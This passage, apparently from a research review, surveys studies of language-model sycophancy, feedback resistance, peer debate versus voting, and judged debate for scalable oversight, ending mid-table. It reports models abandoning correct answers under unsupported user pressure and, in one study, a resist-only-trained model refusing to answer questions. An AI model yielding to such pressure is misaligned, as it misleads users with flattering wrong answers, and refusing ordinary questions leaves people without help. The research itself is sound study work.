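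Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", but the term covers more than refusing to accept feedback. A model may accept that it was wrong and still be unable to do the work correctly. The feedback may also be less clear than it looks. In one example, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the Green Revolution. The feedback implies that another cereal came first without stating that wheat is wrong, and the model gives the same answer again.

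The researchers ruled out several possible causes. The probability a model gave to its first answer didn't predict how well it did after feedback, and neither did the subject's familiarity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The number of reasoning steps a problem needed made little difference. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't be the cause.

Making the model's outputs more random in each round helped only slightly. A better method was to generate 25 answers, discard any that the model had already tried, and choose one of the others at random. Accuracy was still below the target, and this method only makes sense when the earlier answers are known to be wrong.

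As in the early self-correction experiments, the process stopped once an answer was right, so the break rate was zero by design. The results can't show whether these models would also have given up right answers.

### Giving up a right answer without a reason

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the opposite failure, which they call unsupported yielding, in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. After a model answered a question correctly, a user said they thought a specific wrong answer was right, without giving a reason, and asked whether the model was sure. Four small open models abandoned between 17.1% and 73.6% of their correct answers, averaged over four datasets.

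The apparent conflict with Feedback Friction may come from the kind of feedback each test used. The users in this test named an answer that the model could adopt, while the feedback from GPT-4.1 mini in Feedback Friction withheld the answer, so the model had to work it out. A model could be quick to accept other people's answers but poor at using their explanations.

A single model can also be both stubborn and easily swayed. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment led by Google DeepMind in which Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right. They had made up the other model, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first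 answer.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When it could see the answer, it changed only if the advice disagreed. Some of the gap is due to chance, because a model that can't see its first answer partly answers afresh, and the researchers used a setting that makes outputs vary. But seeing the answer also made Gemma more confident in it, which shouldn't have happened, because its own answer gave it no new information about the city.

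Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to judge whether models gave advice the right weight. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer and hears from an adviser that is right 70% of the time. If the adviser disagrees, the model should become 50% sure, a fall of 20 points. If the adviser agrees, it should become about 84% sure, a rise of 14 points. Because the model should react more strongly to disagreement in this case, the researchers compared each change in confidence with the change given by Bayes' rule. They found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave opposing advice too much weight relative to supporting advice. Hiding a model's first answer would remove its attachment to that answer but would not correct this overreaction to criticism.

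### Separating pressure from evidence

A model that changes its answer after an objection may be yielding to pressure or responding to evidence. Ma and colleagues distinguish the two with a two-turn test. The model first answers each question on its own. If its answer is right, the second message applies pressure, as described above. If its answer is wrong, the second message gives evidence for the right one, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution, and correcting the answer counts as rational updating. The yielding rate is thus a break rate for objections without evidence, and the updating rate is a fix rate for sound evidence.

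They presented the evidence in two ways, as a "reference note" and as something the user thinks. The table shows averages over TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects), EX-FEVER (claims to mark true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems).

| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the same note from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
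| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Attributing the evidence to the user lowered updating by 7 to 15 points. Some caution about users is reasonable when a model can't check what they say, but the same models readily accepted users' bare assertions. On EX-FEVER, Llama 3.2 3B gave up 96.8% of its right answers when a user merely named the opposite verdict, but corrected only 57.3% of its wrong answers when a user gave it sound evidence. The bare assertion may have had more effect, despite being a worse reason, because it states a verdict, while the evidence leaves the model to draw the conclusion.

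### What happens when training discourages yielding

The researchers next tried to stop the yielding by training with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two replies more likely and the worse one less likely. One set of reply pairs trained the model to keep right answers under pressure, a second trained it to accept evidence, and a third combined the two. The changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were as follows.

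| Training | TruthfulQA (yielding / updating) | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −26.6 / +0.1 | −41.9 / +9.6 | −32.9 / −53.7 | −25.9 / −18.3 |
| Accept evidence | +20.7 / +7.8 | −26.4 / +11.5 | +4.2 / −12.5 | +11.7 / +15.0 |
| Both | −20.8 / +11.9 | −46.9 / +13.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

*Updating is measured with reference notes.*

On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure removed most of its ability to respond to evidence. It gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also updated its answers 53.7 points less often on reference notes and 48.9 points less often on evidence from the user. Before training, on a separate sample, it had updated about 80% of the time on reference notes and about 56% of the time on users' evidence, so after training it must have ignored users' evidence almost entirely.

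Given these fix and break rates, whether the training helps overall depends on how often the model's first answer is right. Suppose the model gets pressure after every right answer and a reference note after every wrong one. If *a* is the share of answers that start right, the training helps only when 32.9*a* is greater than 53.7(1 − *a*), or when starting accuracy is above 62%. Llama started at about 62.6%, so it would have roughly broken even, but the training also lowered the accuracy of its first answers by 7.1 points. The training would look even worse if users seldom challenged right answers.

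On PopQA, however, the same kind of training reduced yielding by even more and improved updating. Across the four models and four datasets, it reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but in 9 of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. Some of these losses were tiny, such as Llama 3.1's 3-point drop on users' evidence in TruthfulQA, which amounts to roughly two questions. The other four cases all involved Qwen3-8B, which was the least inclined to yield before the training and yielded more after it.

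Training on both examples where the model should stand firm and examples where it should change its answer largely solved the problem for Llama 3.1 on EX-FEVER. The model kept most of the reduction in yielding, with no loss of updating. Much of the harm there evidently came from training only on examples where it should stand firm. But joint training reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in only 10 of the 16 cases. On AQuA, Llama 3.1 yielded more after joint training than before.

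All four models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may separate the two behaviours better. The test also leaves out false and conflicting evidence. Since every note supports the right answer, a model that always followed the last thing it read would get a perfect updating score.

### Sycophancy as a fault in weighing information

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models revise their answers in response to whatever information appears in the conversation. In their view, this is generally useful, but it leads to sycophancy about facts when a model gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claim. They think the usual explanation, that sycophancy is an attempt to please the user, puts too much emphasis on the user.

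One study tested two recent models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. It added a sentence to each question that endorsed a plausible wrong option, and varied the source to which the sentence was attributed. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user more often than an unnamed acquaintance. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's option.

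The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, with stated accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90%. Bayes' rule calls for a change in that direction, but the right amount depends on the number of options. Suppose a model is 70% sure of one option out of ten and considers the other nine equally likely. A source then names one of those nine. If the source spreads its own mistakes evenly, the probabilities should be:

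| Source's accuracy | Model's first answer | Source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 7% |
| 50% | 55% | 24% |
| 90% | 19% | 74% |

The model should switch only for the source that is right 90% of the time. With ten options, a source that is right half the time is informative, since a random guess would be right a tenth of the time, but it isn't reliable enough to overturn this answer.

To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them in some runs that only an independent grader would see their answer. The user's false claim swayed the models about as much as when the user could see the answer. In separate checks, the models understood who would see the answer and used that information when it mattered. The result doesn't rule out that the models learned to defer to users through training for approval, because a habit learned that way could persist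 even when the user won't see the answer.

The next comparison used equal numbers of questions that a model had answered correctly and incorrectly. The added sentence endorsed a wrong answer to the questions the model had got right, and the correct answer to those it had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5.

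Neither model was good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, although Opus 5 looks better on a measure of the user's influence alone. If these averages weight the two groups equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the correct answers from trustworthy sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of those sources' wrong answers. The prompts asked for only the letter of an option and the sources gave no arguments, so the models could check the answers only against their own knowledge. They might well do better with reasons to examine.

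System prompts that warned models about deferring to users, without mentioning other sources, made them less responsive to trustworthy sources as well as to users. The two effects were closely correlated across the frontier models (0.87, where 1 is perfect). A developer who adds such a prompt and tests only for sycophancy would therefore miss part of its effect.

### Why the two behaviours are hard to separate

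Both groups looked inside smaller models for a mechanism shared by yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons with the most influence on yielding and the 50 with the most influence on updating. On TruthfulQA, the two sets shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions. But the researchers measured both shifts against a conversation with no second message, so some of the similarity may come from receiving any follow-up.

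Shapira and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the models and observed the effect. They used only examples of sycophancy to estimate which parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B supported it. They then excluded the parameters that mattered most for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the rest to zero, out of the billions in each model. The models became less sycophantic, and their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts, reference works and tools.

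When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same. Repeating the original selection with a fresh sample of sycophancy examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same parameters but not all, so some methods could affect one more than the other. Ma and colleagues tried adjusting the models' activity along directions they had made independent of each other. This increased the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to only 10 out of 36, in a test of just 120 questions.

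### Training on good and bad persuasion

Before these results, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models both to resist false claims and to accept true ones in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the system generated several possible replies and continued the discussion from each. A reply earned a point if its answer was right and another for every right answer that came after it, so it could score well by rejecting a false claim or by accepting a true one. The researchers balanced the number of examples of each kind and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

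Llama 3.1 70B was tested on new dialogues. Half contained attempts to talk it out of a right answer, and the other half offered the right answer in place of a wrong one.

| Training | Kept the right answer | Accepted the correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

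Balanced training also kept the model from abandoning correct answers when a user questioned them without giving a reason. On other trivia questions, this kind of challenge reduced the untrained model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the model with balanced training stayed at about 73%. Training the model only to resist produced unstable results, and in some runs the model refused to answer questions.

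For a smaller model with the same training, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict almost 96% of its decisions to switch or keep its answer from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. How confident either side sounded had no significant effect. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it rated more plausible. That works well for trivia the model has partly learned, but it could lead the model to reject a true, surprising fact, even if someone supplied a document proving it.

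Ma and colleagues pursued the same aim two years later with joint training, using evidence that often contained facts the model didn't know. Their results were more mixed, perhaps because the task is harder. They also combined their two sets of examples without balancing them, so Llama 3.1, for instance, learned from 336 examples of resisting pressure and 875 of accepting evidence. The earlier study tested its models mostly on the kind of trivia they had trained on.

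### A test for sound, empty and wrong critiques

Developers can combine these methods to test how well a model weighs critiques of its own work. They give the model tasks with known answers and record its first answer to each. They then reply with one of three kinds of critique, as in this version of the pen example, where the correct total is £28.80.

| Critique | First answer | Example | What the model should do |
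|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £29.80 | "36 minus 7.20 isn't 29.80." | Correct it |
| Empty | £28.80 | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Check it and keep it |
| Wrong | £28.80 | "The discount covers only the pens beyond the tenth." | Keep it |

The wrong critiques should be as specific, polite and confident as the sound ones, or the model may learn to tell them apart by style. They should also contradict something the model can check, such as the wording of the question. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a change was justified depends on the support available at the time, even if the new answer later turns out to be wrong. A model that follows a convincing forgery it could not have detected has been unlucky, and developers would learn little about its judgement by counting this as a failure.

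The same principle applies when a change makes the answer correct. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as a shift towards a user's view that weakens the model's regard for truth and evidence, whether or not the final answer is false. It is therefore worth raising empty objections to some wrong answers too. A model that rechecks the sum and finds the mistake has done well, but one that apologises and picks another number may get the right answer by luck.

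Some sound critiques should identify the fault without stating the answer, so that a model can't seem good at updating just by copying the answer. Another group of tasks should get a neutral message, such as a request for a final answer, to measure how often the model changes its answer when nobody has objected. Developers can then subtract that rate from the rates measured after critiques.

They should then repeat the test, attributing the same critique to different sources, such as the user, an expert and a tool. If the model can check the critique, the source should make little difference. The source matters more when an objection gives no reasons, because the critic's record is then the only evidence that the objection is right. A model may reasonably reconsider if the reviewer rarely objects to correct work, and keep its answer if the reviewer objects to everything.

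Each combination of critique and source needs enough answers to give a reasonably precise rate. With 200 answers, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points either way. Developers can run the test before and after changing a prompt or retraining the model, and reject a change that helps the model keep its right answers only by making it keep its wrong ones too.

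## Debate among models that revise their own answers

In peer debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise, so each of them is both author and critic. The group's answer usually comes from a vote at the end. (Debate can also serve to inform a judge, who then decides, but here the debaters settle the answer themselves.)

### The procedure and its missing comparison

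Most later experiments follow a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. With three debaters and two rounds of debate, it works as follows:

1. Each debater answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each debater receives the question, its own answer and the other two answers. The prompt asks it to treat the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.
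3. The debaters repeat the second step with the updated answers.
4. The system takes the most common final answer.

Suppose two debaters price the twelve pens at £28.80, and the third prices them at £34.80 because it discounts only the pens beyond the tenth. In the second step, the third debater sees that the other two applied the discount to the whole bill, and it can reread the question. But the other two also see the £34.80 solution, and either might switch to it.

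On six tasks, including answering factual questions and choosing chess moves, models that debated did better than a single model that reasoned step by step or reflected on its own answer. The researchers also reported that debated answers contained fewer false claims about things the models were unsure of.

The procedure makes nine model calls, though, while a single answer takes one. Asking a model the same question nine times and taking the most common answer also tends to improve accuracy, without any discussion. Debate should therefore be compared with a vote among independent answers that uses the same number of calls. Later papers still report comparisons with single models. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), for example, reports that models that exchanged feedback once beat single models in 19 of 21 settings, but that result can't show how much of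 the gain a vote would have achieved.

### Voting without the debate

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. They had five copies of a model answer each question, then compared a vote on those first answers with a vote taken after the copies had debated. The table shows results for two rounds of debate in which every copy saw every answer.

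| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B (one answer / debate / vote) | Llama 3.1 8B (one answer / debate / vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 / 76.0 / 99.0 | 73.2 / 82.0 / 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 / 88.7 / 94.0 | 73.9 / 79.3 / 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 / 80.5 / 79.4 | 74.4 / 78.7 / 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 / 55.6 / 54.0 | 37.9 / 52.4 / 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 78.8 / 80.3 / 80.3 | 62.7 / 67.7 / 69.3 |
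| CommonSenseQA | 81.5 / 85.7 / 83.0 | 67.7 / 72.7 / 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF (which reply people prefer) | 47.7 / 49.7 / 48.7 | 44.4 / 52.3 / 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 / 73.8 / 76.9 | 62.0 / 69.3 / 72.4 |

On average, voting alone gained more than debate followed by a vote. It used only the five opening answers, while two rounds of debate took fifteen calls, so voting would probably have led by more on an equal budget. More rounds of debate didn't help either, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

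The results varied by task. For Qwen, the vote's average advantage came entirely from the two arithmetic tests. On the other five benchmarks, debate matched the vote or beat it by less than three points. For Llama, the vote beat debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

The result held for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the two benchmarks tested. On GSM8K, for instance, it scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. When the debaters had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, debate did slightly better than the vote on the medical questions (up to 84.2%, compared with 82.4%) but not on the arithmetic.

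### Why discussion can leave the average unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model each debater's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer. A debater gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the points. After each round, the debater adds one point for every answer it has seen.

Suppose three debaters each start with two points for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, so each has a 2/3 chance of being right. If two answer correctly and one doesn't, each debater adds two points for the right answer and one for the wrong one. Each then has four points for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its chance of being right next time is still 2/3.

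The opening answers could have come out differently, and then the debaters' beliefs would move:

| Debaters right at first | How often this happens | Chance that each is right next time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 in 27 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12 in 27 | 4/6 |
| 1 | 6 in 27 | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1 in 27 | 2/6 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle column, is exactly 2/3, the chance each debater started with. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. Debate can move a particular group towards the truth or away from it, but these shifts cancel out across many questions.

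The vote can still get worse. If two of the three debaters start out right, an immediate vote is certain to be right. After another round, each debater has a 2/3 chance of being right, so the majority is right only about 74% of the time (20/27). If only one debater starts out right, an immediate vote would fail, and the extra round gives the group a 50% chance. Across all possible starting answers, the vote is right 74.1% of the time before the debate and 72.4% after it. Voting works by cancelling independent errors, but debaters that have read the same answers no longer err independently. Using the three extra calls to get three more independent answers would have made the vote right 79.0% of the time, with ties broken at random.

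The theorem assumes that each debater's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the debaters it reads. That is a reasonable approximation for copies of one model that all see one another's answers. The theorem also assumes that every answer gets the same weight, regardless of how good the reasoning behind it is. When Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual debaters, it barely changed from round to round, so their debaters behaved much as if they were only counting how many others gave each answer.

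They then tried to make debaters more likely to settle on the correct answer. Preventing debaters from changing a correct answer raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3% in five-round debates. Like the early self-correction experiments, this method requires knowing the correct answers. Two practical versions used the majority's answer instead. In one, debaters that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in the other, debaters adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both beat ordinary debate on average, but neither beat the plain vote.

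### When a correct minority can win

Voting favors the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, collecting more votes makes the group more likely to fail. Debate would be valuable if it could lead the group to a right answer that most of its members had missed.

Hu and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem under which it can, as Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. In this theory, each response comes from some underlying concept of the problem, and debaters read one another's responses to infer which concept is correct. The theorem has three conditions:

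- Once the concept is fixed, a debater's next response doesn't depend on the question or on what others have said.
- At least one opening response fits the true concept better than it fits any other.
- Some further technical conditions hold, which Yoa and colleagues describe as mild.

If so, the debated answer is right more often than a vote on the opening answers.

Unlike in the tally model, a response can count for more than one vote. Suppose two debaters answer £34.80 and one answers £28.80, and a reader initially thinks the two interpretations of the discount equally likely. If each answer is twice as likely under the interpretation it supports, the odds for £28.80 are 2 to 4, and the reader sides with the majority. But if the third debater quotes the words "off the whole bill", its response might be eight times as likely under the correct interpretation. The odds for £28.80 then become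 8 to 4, a probability of 67%.

A persuasive wrong solution could shift the odds just as far in the other direction. The first condition is also doubtful for language models, since copies of one model may make the same mistake for the same reason. A reader who treats their answers as separate evidence will then count that mistake several times. The theorem also compares debate with a vote on the opening answers, which uses fewer model calls than debate does.

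The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about how debaters use what they read. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models weigh the reasons given for an answer or go by how many debaters support it.

### Giving way to the group

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tracked how models changed their answers during debate. They formed ten groups of three debaters from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Each group debated for two rounds on questions from CommonSenseQA, GSM8K and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

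The vote was less accurate after the debate than before it in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. Many of these losses were smaller than the margin of error, but some were large, such as the drop from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU for the group of one Llama and two Mistrals. Debate also improved some results, including those of the group with one of each model, which rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on GSM8K.

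Models in the debates changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model shared it. Telling the models that they would be paid only for correct answers didn't reliably reduce these losses, and in many cases the losses grew.

A debater is sometimes right to give way to a majority. If the other debaters are equally able and have worked independently, two of them agreeing on a different answer is good evidence against its own. But a count of answers doesn't show whether they worked independently, so the debater needs to examine their reasoning.

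*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles to study this more closely. In each puzzle, some players always tell the truth, some always lie, and some may do either. The debaters have to work out each player's type from what the players say. They first propose a full solution, then discuss one player at a time and may revise their view of that player before moving on.

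| Players in the puzzle | Average debater, before / after | Group vote, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% / 77.1% | 17.3% / 69.3% |
| 6 | 27.1% / 55.6% | 6.0% / 46.7% |
| 8 | 22.7% / 44.9% | 3.3% / 36.0% |

These are the largest gains from peer debate described here, but they don't isolate the effect of discussion. With eight players, each of the three debaters goes through about 18 steps, so a fair comparison would be a vote among about 54 independent solutions. Discussing one player at a time also makes the models work through the puzzle more carefully, which a single model could do alone. The group's opening votes were also unusually poor, solving fewer puzzles than the average debater, probably because two weak models often outvoted one strong one.

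Debaters that began a discussion in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams.

Such reversals were rare, but in a regression they had the largest positive association with the final score, and the association grew with puzzle size. This makes sense, because a debater can change the group's answer by leaving a wrong majority but not by joining a correct one. A regression can't show that the reversals caused the whole improvement, but it suggests they may be a source of debate's benefit.

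In the regressions, groups also scored 8.5 points higher when the opening answers had no clear majority, other things being equal. A second pass through the discussion and letting debaters see one another's confidence made no clear difference. The strength of the models mattered much more, and groups of only weak models gained little from any change to the format.

### A correct proposal and a way to recognise it

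Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, offered an explanation that fits these mixed results. Debate can recover an answer that the vote missed only if at least one debater proposed it and the group then recognises it as correct. They define "recoverable headroom" as the share of questions on which someone proposes the right answer but the majority chooses a wrong one.

The change in accuracy compared with a vote on the opening answers is then

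headroom × share recovered + questions nobody got right × share newly solved − questions the vote got right × share spoiled

The calculation with fix and break rates can be extended to a group. Suppose a vote without debate gets 70 of 100 questions right. On another 20, one debater has the right answer but is outvoted, and on the last 10 nobody has it. If debate corrects 30% of the 20 and 10% of the 10 but makes 5% of the 70 wrong, the net gain is 6 + 1 − 3.5 = 3.5 questions. If it makes 10% of the 70 wrong, it loses 7 questions and there is no net gain.

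Recovering correct minority answers can substantially improve accuracy. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. Recovering all 175 answers would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%, but always siding with the dissenter would have been wrong on about three-quarters of the splits.

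Recognising when the minority is right is harder. When He and colleagues asked a language model to read the debates and decide whether to overturn the vote, it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. A small statistical classifier did better. Of its reversals that changed whether the group was right, 81.2% were improvements. Its inputs included whether the dissenter had held firm and brought new arguments, along with GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning. For each dataset, the researchers chose the threshold for overturning a vote that gave the largest gain on predictions for that same dataset, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

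Zhao and colleagues tested whether debaters respond to the quality of an argument. They took debates in which both right and wrong answers had been proposed, removed the stated answers from the explanations, and showed debaters either a sound explanation or an unsound one of equal length. On both datasets and with both models tested, Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B, the sound explanation moved the debater further towards the right answer than the unsound one did, so these models were not just following the most popular answer. In a related test, three messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, but this is weaker evidence, because a debater could improve just by following whatever the messages said.

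They also compared debate among four debaters with a vote among 20 independent answers, on a similar budget. Ordinary debate averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.6% for the vote, and 60.1% with OLMo 3 7B, compared with 58.2%. This is some of the best evidence for debate, since the vote used at least as many model calls. But more than three-quarters of debate's lead with Qwen came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the vote scored higher with both models.

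To get more correct proposals, Zhao and colleagues made many slightly altered versions of each model by adding random noise to its parameters. They then chose four whose answers complemented one another, instead of the four with the best individual scores. A method that chose them without an answer key raised the averages to 76.2% and 61.5%. In repeated runs, it beat ordinary debate by about one point with each model.

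Debate did more than help choose among the opening answers. Across four groups and five benchmarks, a final judging step applied to the opening answers raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%. With the same step, accuracy reached 78.3% after two rounds of debate and 78.5% after three.

However, debate also discards correct answers. In one group tested on 300 questions, at least one debater started with the right answer on 84.0% of them, while a vote on the opening answers was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. The debate had therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement over the opening vote, and the rest was lost as the debaters came to agree. A system should keep the opening answers so that a later check can recover a correct one that its author abandoned.

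### Debating only when a model is unsure

Most of the computation in debate goes to questions where debate doesn't change the answer. Yoa and colleagues propose a system in which one model, the leader, answers first and consults others only if its answer seems uncertain. Another model challenges the answer if the lowest probability the leader gave to any word in it falls below a threshold, or if the leader spread its probability over many alternatives. If the revised answer is still uncertain, a second model offers support, and an expert may follow. Only the leader revises its answer, so the models can't all drift towards one another.

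With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, the results were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate, three models and two rounds | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Consulting only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Five such runs and a vote | 88.0% | 5,400 |

The lead over the vote is four questions in 500, so the clear benefit is saving about four-fifths of the tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, accuracies on the same problems were all between 73.0% and 74.2%. The table also shows that counting calls can make debate look more efficient than it is. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote because its nine calls included other models' solutions to discuss, while the vote's seven calls were short.

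Confidence was a useful but limited guide to whether an answer was right. On MATH-500, answers were right 85.5% of the time when the lowest probability was at least 0.99, and 50.9% when it was below 0.50. About one in seven of the most confident answers was therefore wrong, and the system would never question them. The method also can't tell whether another model would help, which is the same weakness that low confidence has as a trigger for consulting an advisor. The rule has no upper limit on uncertainty, so it would also trigger debate on questions the model knows nothing about, although Yoa and colleagues say it avoids this.

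### Choosing a vote, a debate or a checker

Voting is the best default when answers are short enough to compare and the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. It takes little compute, the calls can run at the same time, and it avoids the risk that debate will change a right answer to a wrong one. Arithmetic is the clearest case because mistakes tend to differ between attempts.

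If a program can test the answers, running it on every distinct answer is better than having the models debate them. The program can accept a correct answer that only one model gave, and the other answers don't affect its result. However, it catches only the errors it tests for.

Debate is worth trying when there is no such checker, the right answer is often in the minority, and the debaters are strong enough to judge an argument on its merits. Models with different strengths are more likely than copies of one model to propose an answer that would otherwise be missing. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) makes a related point about three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that judged claims against the same documents. More debate can't reveal a source that none of them received, so in that case a search is more useful than another round.

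The inability to take a simple vote on essays and summaries is a weak reason to use debate instead. When Choi and colleagues had models debate their summaries of news articles, the scores for overlap with reference summaries hardly changed.

Developers can measure how often a right answer loses the vote by collecting several independent answers to a sample of questions with known answers. If this seldom happens, debate can recover few right answers. If it happens often, developers can keep the opening answers, have the models debate only the questions on which those answers disagree, and compare the result with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

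## Debate before a weaker judge

In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who couldn't settle the question alone decides between them. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Peer debate, by contrast, usually ends in a vote among the debaters. Researchers study judged debate mainly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem known as scalable oversight.

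### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through judged debate. Two debaters receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate.

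The debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single point, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to count all the primes up to 100. Alice claims there are 26, and Bob disagrees. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge can test.

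| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, so Bob wins. He needed six choices, and for a range of a million numbers he would have needed about 20. If Alice had given the right count at every stage, Bob would have had no false claim to pick.

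Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle far harder problems by judging a debate than by checking one model's answer. Real debaters aren't perfect, so the proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can show where this is true. In their experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, and debate raised its accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents chose which pixels to show but couldn't falsify them, which made lying harder than it is in words.

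### Consultancy and the hidden text

To show that the argument between two debaters helps, researchers need to compare it with advice from one model. In 2023, Michael and colleagues introduced such a comparison, called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

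In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. A program marked any quotation that matched the text, and the researchers told the judge to trust only marked quotations.

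| Help given to the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
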